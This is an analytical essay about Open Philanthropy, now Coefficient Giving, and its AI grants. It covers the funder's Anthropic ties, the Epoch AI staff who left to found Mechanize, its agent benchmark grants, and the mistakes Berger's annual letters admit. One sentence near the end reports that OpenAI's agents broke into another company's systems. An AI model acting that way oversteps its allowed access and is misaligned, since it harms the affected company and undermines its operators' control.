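Coefficient Giving may soon advise people who made their fortunes at Anthropic. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and, along with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new money. When Smith said that some people see Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not". He said that it didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the hostility between the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it tried to get on with both sides. He added that it worked on many of the same issues as the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired away one of his colleagues.

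That is believable as a description of day-to-day relations but less convincing as a statement about stakes. Coefficient Giving's main funder, who sits on its board, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Coefficient Giving's co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

Future donations could matter more than any of this. The $40 billion a year is a rough estimate of what donors enriched by Anthropic and OpenAI might give if they spent a tenth of their charitable assets annually. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come to Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are "just [a] bunch of individuals". But even a small share would change the organisation. If it advised on 1% of the co-founders' pledge, that would be $1.1 billion, more than half of what it expects to give to all causes in 2026.

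Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. How much they can give then will depend on Anthropic's share price. A funder hoping for those gifts has a reason to avoid saying anything that would hurt the company or offend its employees. No evidence was found that Coefficient Giving has softened its views for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

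Luke Muehlhauser, who has led the organisation's grantmaking on AI governance and writes on the EA Forum as lukeprog, has tried to dispel suspicions of this kind. In a post written before the organisation changed its name, he said that frontier AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He added that several grantees did so regularly, but he thought it happened too rarely. He also acknowledged that some organisations might prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to particular AI companies, which is one of the few public admissions from its staff that those connections have drawbacks.

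When readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticized AI companies, Muehlhauser posted a list of examples that a colleague had compiled. He called it a convenience sample, meaning that the colleague had collected whatever was easy to find. He later withdrew two entries because the writers worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. The list is good evidence that people could take Open Philanthropy's money and still criticize AI companies, but it can't show how many kept quiet, because it includes only people who spoke up.

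The largest public attack on Anthropic so far came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Open Philanthropy once funded, led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The last charge may concern Karnofsky's work, because he spent much of his first six months at Anthropic on what the next version of its main safety policy should look like.

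Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. Open Philanthropy gave the institute one of its largest AI safety grants in 2017. So at least two groups that took Open Philanthropy's money have now joined a campaign against the company to which it has the closest personal ties. This supports Muehlhauser's claim that grantees feel free to disagree, though a group that no longer relies on a funder has less to lose by doing so.

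No response from Coefficient Giving to the statement was found. A funder needn't comment on every open letter, and either supporting or opposing this one would have annoyed people it works with. The closest thing to a response came the next day, when Moskovitz called for Anthropic and its competitors to slow down, but he spoke as an investor rather than for the organisation.

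## What was said when Epoch AI staff left to found Mechanize?

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded since 2022, announced Mechanize, a company that would try to automate the whole economy. Karnofsky and Carlsmith said they went to Anthropic to help make AI safer, whereas the founders of Mechanize wanted AI to take over ordinary work as soon as possible. Critics therefore had a simpler complaint, that money meant to reduce the risks from AI had supported people who then set out to speed up its development.

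Epoch's director answered many of the critics, but a search of the press, forums and social media found no statement from Open Philanthropy, its staff or Moskovitz about the departures. Open Philanthropy has since given Epoch far more money than it had before.

### What Epoch does and what it received

Epoch studies trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use, and forecasts where they lead. It also builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath, its best known, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Luke Muehlhauser explained Open Philanthropy's AI grants around the end of 2024, he named Epoch as an example of "basic knowledge production". He wrote that Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risks from AI were, which were most worrying and when they might arrive, so it had mostly funded research and training people, and had done less to promote particular remedies.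 On that reasoning, good forecasts are worth funding whether they are alarming or reassuring.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. These are the ones from Open Philanthropy and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
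| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | A public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The second grant's purpose is taken from Open Philanthropy's own description, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the two-year grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does, possibly because that is when Open Philanthropy published it. Mechanize therefore launched either halfway through the two years, by Epoch's date, or soon after they began.

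Open Philanthropy placed the two-year grant in its programme on the risks from advanced AI, and wrote that it would help people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast the economic effects of advanced AI. The future founders of Mechanize worked on this subject. In March 2025, a month before Mechanize launched, Epoch published a model of how AI might automate the economy. Epoch's author page for its director, Jaime Sevilla, lists all three founders among the model's nine authors. By then Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.3 million.

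### A company to automate all work

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and been its associate director from the start. In its announcement, Mechanize promised to build "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" that would allow "the full automation of the economy". The founders expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs rather than brilliant research. They pointed out that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They also predicted much higher living standards, which they wanted to bring about "as soon as possible".

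A virtual work environment is a simulated workplace for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent gets a job, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a fault in unfamiliar code, and software grades the result. A developer can use the same environment as a benchmark, by recording the grades, or to train the model, by repeatedly adjusting it to make successful behaviour more likely. Epoch's experience in measuring AI was therefore directly useful to a company that wanted to improve it.

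Mechanize started with software development, Besiroglu told The Decoder (*Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*). Its early backers included Jeff Dean, a senior scientist at Google, and Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Karnofsky about the OpenAI grant. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Google said to be poaching AI coding team* (2026). Ifeng also names Adam D'Angelo, one of the four OpenAI directors who removed Altman, as an investor. In May 2026 Mechanize released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance.

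The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* reported that by August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. The deal went through, according to Sina's *Google completes its talent acquisition of Mechanize* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers moved to Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and Mechanize carried on under a new chief executive. No confirmed final price was found. Google's recent models had been weak at programming, the skill Mechanize worked on.

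When Mechanize launched, one commenter on the EA Forum thought people were taking it far too seriously. The commenter wrote that start-ups with wild ambitions usually fail, and gave Vicarious as an example. Moskovitz had used the same company to argue that OpenAI could have survived without the grant. The commenter's objection is much weaker now that Google has hired the Mechanize team. The size of the deal shows what Google was willing to pay to catch up with its competitors, but it is a poor measure of how much sooner advanced AI will arrive, since Google would have kept working on programming without Mechanize.

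### What Epoch and its director said

Epoch shared the announcement on X and wished the founders well. Some readers took this as tacit approval, but it could also have been ordinary politeness towards colleagues, one of whom had helped to start Epoch. Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left by then, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". Epoch did not immediately comment for that article.

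Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote on X that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner. He wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but he was concerned that a few people might gain too much power or that humanity might gradually lose control of its affairs. He also said that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family, and that getting explosive growth in 10 years rather than 20 might make a big difference to his older relatives.

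He said he would not personally choose to wait 100 years to cut the chance that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if waiting cut the risk by a factor of 100. He added that he didn't think anyone actually faced this choice.

Some effective altruists were dismayed, since the movement asks people to give everyone's interests equal weight. Others replied that hardly anyone in the movement cares as much about strangers as about family. The best objection was that Sevilla's concern for his relatives could affect how he did his job. Faster AI would help them only by helping everyone their age, but older people have less to lose from a catastrophe in 30 years and more to gain from a medical breakthrough in 10. Someone who thinks mainly of elderly relatives may therefore accept risks that would not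 be worth taking for children. This doesn't show that Epoch's work was affected, and none of the critics gave an example of a distorted forecast.

Sevilla commented on the EA Forum to separate his opinions from Epoch's. He wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and explaining every change took time. The staff held "a plurality of views", which he thought helped them work out what would happen. He pointed out that people who were much more worried than he was relied heavily on Epoch's research. He said he was staying at Epoch and had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

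Epoch's official position is similar. It describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and accepts that many of its projects may help advance the technology. It says it chooses them mainly to improve public understanding. It also does paid work for AI companies, and aims to charge at least what industry consultants would so that donors don't subsidise those companies. It invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more money when its work matters most, the same reason Tallinn gave for his own investments.

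### Was Epoch ever a safety organisation?

Much of the anger came from people who thought safety researchers had changed sides. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the other early reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it "particularly jarring" that people who measured AI for the public good were using that work to speed it up. He thought people in AI safety were very good at finding ways to influence AI and tended to use them as fast as possible.

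Besiroglu told Ngo that he and his co-founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed. Lin wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI development, and that he didn't feel betrayed. Ngo still thought they had benefited a good deal from the community.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Lin. He thought they had clearly presented safety as a priority in public, and quoted Sevilla's statement from three months earlier that he took AI risks seriously. The quote is weak evidence about the founders of Mechanize, because Sevilla isn't one of them and because someone can take the risks seriously and still want AI to arrive soon.

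The founders' own opinions were easy to find. One EA Forum commenter listened to three podcasts featuring them and concluded that they did not believe the usual arguments about AI risk at all. The commenter thought the last hour or so of a recorded debate between Barnett and Erdil came close to openly mocking those arguments. Another commenter replied that Epoch had raised money on the forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024, so without a disclaimer, readers could reasonably assume that Epoch shared some of their concerns. But this commenter saw no good reason to blame the three founders for how Epoch had presented itself.

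People had raised the risk of acceleration with Epoch from the beginning. A reader commenting on *Announcing Epoch*, its founding post on the EA Forum, warned that analysis of AI's future could make people more excited about building larger models. They noted that The Economist had presented Epoch's work under the headline "The blessings of scale", and asked how often internal review had changed a publication. The person who replied recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces of work, none of which had led to a substantive change, but also mentioned at least three decisions that pointed the other way.

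Epoch seems to have been a research group whose results were useful to people worried about AI, including some of its own staff. It did not promise that its staff would share those worries. If so, the founders of Mechanize broke no commitment that critics have identified, and it is more useful to ask what Open Philanthropy knew when it funded them.

Some people who cared about safety did not think the new company was harmful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, welcomed a push towards AI for particular kinds of work, which he considered safer than a race to build a general superintelligence. Ngo replied that the product Mechanize described was one of the least specialised he had heard a company pitch, because an agent that can plan long projects, cope with setbacks and work with others could do almost anything.

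Mowshowitz thought the disagreement depended largely on timing. The founders did not expect AI that could fully replace a remote worker until 2040 or later. If they were right, automating office work would bring decades of benefits before anything more dangerous arrived, but if superintelligence was close, pursuing that automation would leave less time to prepare for it.

### Should the funder have asked more questions?

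One EA Forum commenter argued that if Epoch's funders cared about their grantees' beliefs, it was partly up to the funders to find out. Barnett in particular had been very open about his. The commenter said the funders could have asked for more information or some kind of guarantee, and acknowledged that they might have done so privately.

The nearest thing found to a defence of the Epoch grants is a post Muehlhauser wrote around the end of 2024. He wrote that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with their funder, and that funding someone did not mean endorsing all of their plans. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. However, he wrote the post before Mechanize existed and wasn't discussing what grantees might do next.

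Funding people who disagree with it is a good policy for a funder that wants honest forecasts. If Open Philanthropy paid only people who shared its fears, others would have little reason to believe their results, and the forecasters might overlook evidence that the fears were exaggerated. An Epoch employee made this point on LessWrong after someone suggested that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire, saying that such screening would create "an intellectual bubble".

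The person who had suggested it accepted that danger but was worried about trust. People who work on AI safety talk freely to forecasters, and may stop if forecasters use what they hear to start AI companies. Doctors and lawyers have rules about using their clients' information, and perhaps forecasters should too. A third participant replied that a doctor's rule covers private facts, while this one would restrict how people use their general knowledge and experience. Applied evenly, it would also bind employees who left OpenAI over safety and then used what they had learned there to criticise the company.

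That seems right, and no one in the discussion identified any confidential information that the founders had misused. Another commenter suggested, more practically, that Epoch's mistake was choosing projects such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, and giving Besiroglu influence over the choice. A funder can influence projects by asking which benchmarks a grantee intends to build, who will be able to train on them, and whether a departing employee may take them. Open Philanthropy gave up most of that control when it chose general support.

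### Should Epoch have returned the money?

A commenter in the same thread suggested that Epoch might owe some of its funding back. In February 2023 it had been raising money to last until September 2025. A donor might have agreed to fund it for that long because of what its leaders believed at the time, and those leaders could have changed their minds before they spent the money. The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the political centre while still spending progressives' donations. Such a group might have to offer the money back, or pass it to an organisation the donors would support.

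If Epoch spent the two-year grant evenly, about $2.1 million to $3.8 million remained when Mechanize launched, depending on which grant date is correct. But the comparison with a campaign group isn't very close, as the commenter partly acknowledged. Open Philanthropy paid for data and forecasts, which Epoch continued to publish, rather than for advocacy of a position. Another participant asked whether 80,000 Hours should also refund its donors after deciding to concentrate on AI, and wondered where such a rule would stop.

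Open Philanthropy was by far Epoch AI's largest donor, so it had the most reason to ask for a refund, but I found no sign that it did.

### Did Open Philanthropy pay for Mechanize?

In January 2026 a LessWrong user wrote that Mechanize's founders had been "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". Another user asked for a source and questioned the word "basically". The first user explained that Besiroglu and Erdil had worked at Epoch, which Open Philanthropy funded, but had no evidence that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize. The second user called the claim very misleading because it suggested that Open Philanthropy had actively chosen to support Mechanize. The first user agreed that this was "not correct" and promised to edit the claim.

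The user still thought Open Philanthropy's money had probably supported early work on the company through the founders' salaries. The founders had certainly studied the economics of automation at Epoch. But the user looked for signs that they had started building Mechanize's products there, such as a benchmark of office work, and found none. Researchers in every field develop business ideas while employed by someone else, which is very different from spending a charity's money on a company. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about a month after announcing Mechanize. That period deserves a closer look, but no account was found of what they did during it.

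The user also mentioned a post on X that seemed to imply that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. When Mechanize launched, Habryka had wondered whether it would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks. The price of any sale would determine whether the charity was fairly compensated or its donors had subsidised a private company. No confirmation of a sale was found, though Epoch or its largest funder could easily clarify the matter.

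Marcus Abramovitch, an early investor in Mechanize who is also active in effective altruism, said the founders had no trouble raising money and that his investment had merely replaced part of somebody else's. Moskovitz made a similar argument about OpenAI, but it is more believable for Mechanize, given who the other investors were. However, Abramovitch's argument concerns the company's capital, and Open Philanthropy's critics are mostly asking about the years before, when its grants paid for a place where the three founders could work together and build a reputation. Without those grants, they might have met anyway or gone straight to an AI company, and nobody outside can say how likely that was.

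### Grants for benchmarks of AI agents

A similar complaint about Open Philanthropy predates Mechanize, and in that case Open Philanthropy funded the disputed work directly. It had invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". It recommended $1,045,620 for a Princeton University project, led by Karthik Narasimhan, to measure how well agents do software engineering. Another $547,452 went to Carnegie Mellon University for Graham Neubig's benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants.

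A critic on the EA Forum noticed that both professors also build agents. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source agent that writes software. The critic therefore believed the grants would help advance the abilities they were supposed to measure.

Open Philanthropy had anticipated this objection. In a webinar announcing the programme, Max Nadeau, who worked on it, said that researchers would need to put some effort into making a capable agent to show accurately what existing models could do. He expected them to spend most of their effort on measurement and much less on improving performance. This is a sensible reason to build some agents, because researchers who test a powerful model with clumsy software around it may conclude that it can't do something dangerous when a more skilful user could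 easily make it do so.

Nadeau's answer is about how grantees spend their time, but other developers can use the finished benchmark to improve their models. The Carnegie Mellon project covered much the same kind of office work that Mechanize later set out to automate. One commenter asked whether the researchers would publish the improved agents or use them only in private safety tests. The choice would have made a considerable difference, but no answer was found.

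Others in the thread doubted that the grants were good value. One compared them with a six-month contract at Epoch to lead a mathematics benchmark, which paid about $100,000. Another replied that the amounts looked fairly normal for academic grants, and that outsiders couldn't see what the funder knew about the proposals. No written reply to the complaint from Open Philanthropy's staff was found. Still, they had publicly discussed the risk of acceleration before making these grants, while the 2017 page on the much larger grant to OpenAI did not discuss it.

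### More money for Epoch

Epoch raised more money after Mechanize launched, although a critic on LessWrong had predicted that fundraising would probably get harder because the case that Epoch did more good than harm was now weaker. Epoch dates a grant of $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy to April 2025, the month of the launch. Open Philanthropy may have decided on that grant before it heard the news, but Coefficient Giving must have known about Mechanize when it gave Epoch $26.1 million in 2026. The October grant alone was larger than everything Epoch had received from the organisation between June 2022 and April 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, also gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026.

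Coefficient Giving might have done this for good reasons. Governments and researchers use Epoch's data, and demand for it has grown with the industry. The three people critics objected to had left. A public tracker of data centres also fits Tuna's aim of making frontier AI more visible, and gives AI developers little help in improving their models.

We found no statement in which Coefficient Giving gave these or any other reasons, or said whether the departures came up when it considered the new grants. It may have asked Epoch for new assurances about benchmarks, staff or the sale of its work, but we found no record of any. Explaining its decisions about Epoch would be easier than explaining the OpenAI grant, because it would not require a former director to reveal what happened on another organisation's board.

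## Which successes and mistakes do its annual letters report?

Alexander Berger has published a letter each March since he became sole chief executive. He publicly admits mistakes more regularly in these letters than anywhere else, so they would be a natural place to discuss the OpenAI grant or the people who left Epoch AI.

Berger's first annual letter, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), came out four months after OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) appeared a month before Mechanize launched, and his third letter followed in March 2026. In late 2025, the Stanford Social Innovation Review published his essay *Four Lessons from $4 Billion in Impact-focused Giving*, in which he looked back over more than a decade of grants. Semafor published an interview with him by its editor, Smith, in September 2026.

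Berger admits quite a few mistakes in these five statements, some in detail. None of the mistakes is about speeding up AI, and no mention of the OpenAI grant was found.

| Statement | AI successes claimed | Mistakes or regrets | OpenAI grant | Epoch AI departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berger, March 2024 | Grantees' part in a public warning about extinction, a British summit and an American executive order | Delay on lead poisoning; Wytham Abbey; slow hiring for work on catastrophic risks | No mention found | Had not happened |
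| Berger, March 2025 | Research training, tests of AI agents, Epoch AI's forecasts | Too little spent on technical safety research; slow hiring on information security | No mention found | Had not happened |
| Stanford Social Innovation Review, late 2025 | Building up the field of AI safety | Investing too late in neglected areas, such as lead poisoning | No mention found | No mention found |
| Berger, March 2026 | Having "jumpstarted" AI safety | A slow start on technical safety; his own poor forecasts of AI progress | No mention found | No mention found |
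| Smith, September 2026 | Early bets that have "aged really well"; safety groups that needed philanthropy to exist | None | No mention found | No mention found |

### Wytham Abbey

Berger's clearest admission concerns a historic manor house in Oxfordshire. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, to buy, renovate and run the house as a conference venue. Good Ventures lists the grants as £17.3 million in total, or about $23 million, which is more than three quarters of what OpenAI received.

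Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, when funders had more money for reducing catastrophic risks than they could easily spend. Its staff had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in such work, and many said in-person events had strongly influenced them. Renting a venue for one event often cost $30,000 to $100,000. The staff estimated the real cost of the house in the low millions of dollars, because the charity could resell it. They were also experimenting with being more willing to fund projects that were ready to start.

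A year later FTX collapsed, along with the Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried had financed much of the same work. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants, and the house no longer met it. Berger didn't regard that as a mistake in itself. He argued that if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected funding halves, it had been spending too cautiously.

He regretted not objecting when he was co-chief executive. He had thought that the purchase posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy, and so that it wasn't his place to stop it. He had missed how easily people could mock the house as an "effective altruist castle", which damaged the reputation of many people and organisations that had no part in the decision. He now wanted a higher bar for grants that could look "profligate or irresponsible" at the expense of the communities around Open Philanthropy. He still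 wanted to make large bets that might fail embarrassingly, and he warned that worrying about reputation can paralyse an organisation.

This is a good admission because Berger identified the decision, his part in it, the faulty reasoning behind it and what he would do differently. He had considered how the grant might affect Open Philanthropy, but had not thought enough about how it might affect everyone else. The effect on others also matters for the OpenAI grant, since almost all of any harm from faster AI would fall on people outside Open Philanthropy.

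Berger's lesson is only about how grants look, and his account leaves out that the employee who investigated the grant also sat on the board of the charity that received it. The employee disclosed this publicly, and there is no sign of personal gain. Still, some effective altruists thought a different colleague should have assessed such a large grant.

Open Philanthropy had agreed with the charity in advance that it could ask for a sale if the venue proved poor value, and by March 2024 it had asked for one. Some people suspected that its real motive was to escape bad publicity. In the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, Oliver Habryka argued that the house would probably stand empty for years or sell at a large loss. He doubted that a cost-benefit calculation had driven the decision.

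The Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the venue explained in a long reply that they had counted the money saved on events that would have happened elsewhere, the extra events the house made possible, and the chance that people had better conversations there. The running costs exceeded what Open Philanthropy would now pay for those benefits, although the project would have comfortably passed the old standard. The employee then considered whether the charity should keep the house with another donor's help, and concluded that the money tied up in it would do more good elsewhere.

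The evaluator said publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not among the top three. They also conceded that a better result would have led to a closer look at the wider reputational damage, and couldn't say whether Open Philanthropy's leaders would have approved more funding. So Habryka may have been partly right about what would have happened in a closer case. But he got a specific answer from the person who did the work, which critics of the OpenAI grant have never had.

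The charity completed the sale in November 2025. It received £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), about a third of the two grants' total. Some of the difference of more than £11 million paid for renovation and events, so not all of it is a loss on the property. But the difference is far more than the low millions of dollars that Open Philanthropy's staff had expected. No later comment from Berger on the price was found.

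Open Philanthropy may have had an innocent reason for treating Wytham Abbey this way but not OpenAI. It had to decide whether to keep paying for the house, so somebody had to evaluate it, and the charity had to announce the sale. Open Philanthropy may never have faced such a decision about OpenAI. Even so, its staff managed to explain a controversial grant publicly while speaking well of the people who ran the project.

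### The delay on lead poisoning

In the same letter, Berger described a case in which Open Philanthropy had been too cautious. An estimated half of all children in low- and middle-income countries have more lead in their blood than the level at which the World Health Organization recommends action. He set out how long it took Open Philanthropy to respond:

- **2019:** GiveWell makes its first grant on lead, and Open Philanthropy begins to consider the problem as a possible cause.
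- **2021:** Rethink Priorities, a research group, publishes a report that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Open Philanthropy decides that GiveWell has the matter covered.
- **July 2022:** James Snowden, who led GiveWell's work on lead, joins Open Philanthropy and is to bring those grants with him. His new colleagues spend the next nine months on further research, which keeps supporting the case for action.
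- **March 2023:** Open Philanthropy is about to advertise for someone to lead the work, but waits for a review of its overall budget.
- **About six months later:** Lead gets its own budget.

In the two and a half years after the report, Open Philanthropy made only three grants on lead. Berger thought each decision looked reasonable on its own, but together they caused a "painfully long delay". He concluded that Open Philanthropy should fund the most promising opportunities while it kept investigating, even if it later had to cut back.

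Open Philanthropy acted on this lesson in 2024, when it launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund with other donors. The fund raised $104 million to spend over four years. Cari Tuna discussed the delay again in her interview for Stanford PACS, saying that lead harms children irreversibly and that "those are years we can't get back".

Berger didn't estimate how many children the delay had harmed, but readers can see where Open Philanthropy could have chosen differently and check whether it later acted on the lesson. He could write something similar about OpenAI without revealing what Karnofsky heard in board meetings.

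### What he counts as success in AI

In 2024 Berger credited grantees with helping bring about several of the previous year's main events in AI policy. The Center for AI Safety had organised a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Other grantees had contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit, an American executive order and a dialogue between American and Chinese scientists. He called the role of Open Philanthropy's funding "sometimes modest", but thought that without its early work, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help and policymakers would have been slower to act.

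This claim about what would have happened otherwise is fairly plausible, since few other philanthropists were paying for such work. Berger made it without much supporting evidence. We found no similar estimate, even a rough one, of how much sooner AI arrived because of Open Philanthropy's grants.

Berger did respond in that letter to some critics of the AI programme, who had suggested that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate about AI policy. He welcomed hard questions and pointed out that grantees disagreed profoundly with one another. One group had found that language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens, while researchers at RAND, a think tank, had reported that current models did not increase the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that Open Philanthropy made governments too worried about AI, but it doesn't address the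 concern that it made AI arrive too soon.

A year later Berger was less pleased with progress on policy. Talks in the United States Senate had produced no meaningful legislation, California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, and France had sidelined safety at the next international summit. He deserves credit for reporting this so soon after claiming success.

Berger's examples of success in 2025 were mostly technical. Open Philanthropy had spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, and the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. These uses are valuable, and a company gains little commercially from testing whether its model can help start a pandemic. But Berger didn't address the complaint that the benchmarks of office work and software engineering could also help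 developers build better agents.

He also said he was proud of the growing recognition of Epoch AI, and quoted praise for it from The New York Times. The next month, three of its researchers announced Mechanize, which he couldn't have been expected to foresee. In his next letter, in March 2026, Berger used Epoch's index of AI capabilities as evidence that progress wasn't slowing. He also named three senior researchers who had left his own organisation, but he did not mention Mechanize.

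Berger's account of the early AI grants is also incomplete. He wrote in the 2026 letter that, because the field was so small, "we primarily funded talent pipelines and early-stage research centers". In the Stanford Social Innovation Review he similarly described funding several research centres and programmes for people to build relevant skills. That may be a fair description of most of the grants, but not of how the money was divided, since three quarters of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI risk in 2017 went to OpenAI. OpenAI was arguably an early-stage research centre at the time, so the description isn't false. But someone who read only Berger's account would not learn that the largest early grant went to an organisation that became a frontier AI company.

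### Have the early bets aged well?

Berger told Smith that recent progress in AI made him feel the early bets "have aged really well and look quite prescient". He added that events now matched what his colleagues had predicted many years earlier. He had said much the same in his 2025 letter about Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years.

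Open Philanthropy deserves credit for predicting rapid progress in AI. It took AI seriously years before ChatGPT, when many people thought the subject was odd and Berger himself was sceptical. But a correct forecast doesn't show that the grants did good. If the grants sped AI up, they would also have made the forecast look better.

Smith's example of Redwood Research is better evidence because it concerns something a grant achieved. Smith asked whether such safety groups would exist without philanthropy, and Berger replied that they clearly wouldn't. OpenAI turned to Redwood when its own agents broke into another company's systems. But Redwood's success doesn't show whether other early grants did serious harm.

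Berger's 2025 letter also hints that some earlier AI grants had not gone well. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had been slow to expand technical safety work partly because it had difficulty hiring senior people, and partly because of "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". He didn't say which grants had disappointed or why, and the OpenAI grant may not have been among them. His remark to Smith nearly eighteen months later need not contradict this. Early technical research may have achieved little while the training programmes did well, or the research may have looked more useful once AI improved. But readers can't judge whether the early grants turned out well without knowing which ones he had in mind.

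### Regrets about acting too late

Most of the mistakes Berger reports are failures to act soon enough. He thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to act on lead and had also hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks, where its grantmaking grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while programme staff only doubled. He later said it had also been too slow with technical safety grants and with efforts to stop thieves from stealing AI models. More generally, he wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "some of our largest regrets are not investing in neglected areas sooner."

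The word "some" allows for other kinds of regret. Berger also wrote near the end of the essay that the organisation had learned important lessons from bets that didn't succeed, but he gave no examples of them there.

Regrets about acting too late are among the easier ones for a funder to publish. They imply that it chose the right causes and should have done more of what it was already doing, which also encourages new donors. Regretting that it sped up AI would mean admitting that some of the money should have gone elsewhere or come with conditions. The admissions of lateness may still be sincere, and the delay on lead was probably harmful, but these admissions are weak evidence that Berger would report a grant that had backfired.

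Wytham Abbey is one exception to the pattern, because Berger accepted that the grant had hurt people outside the organisation. He also admitted that Open Philanthropy had been very wrong to expect the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, and that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much better predictions than he had.

Berger came closest to discussing harm from AI safety work in his 2025 letter. He had not predicted how strongly opponents of AI regulation would organise, and he wondered whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had contributed to the backlash. In a footnote, he suggested that the original version of the California bill had turned some thoughtful people against regulation. But he was writing about politics and about advocates in general, and he didn't ask whether any of his organisation's grants had paid for the oversteps.

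Open Philanthropy also recognises that faster technology can be dangerous. In his 2024 letter, Berger described a new programme to speed up growth and innovation "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technology". So it seems unlikely that the letters omit AI acceleration because nobody had thought of it.

Open Philanthropy's public list of "notable lessons" doesn't cover the OpenAI grant, Epoch AI, or whether Open Philanthropy's grants had sped up AI. The list was still online in September 2025, after the launch of Mechanize. However, it is mostly a reading list on how to choose causes and make grants, so it would be an odd place to review any one grant.

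### Reasons he may have left it out

The letters have a lot to cover. Open Philanthropy was making hundreds of grants a year across about a dozen programmes, and Berger also used the letters to recruit staff and attract donors, so a grant that ended in 2020 could easily be left out of a report on 2023 or 2024. This explanation is less convincing for the 2026 letter and the essay, in which he looked back over a decade or more. It also doesn't explain why he left out Mechanize, which launched in the year the 2026 letter covered.

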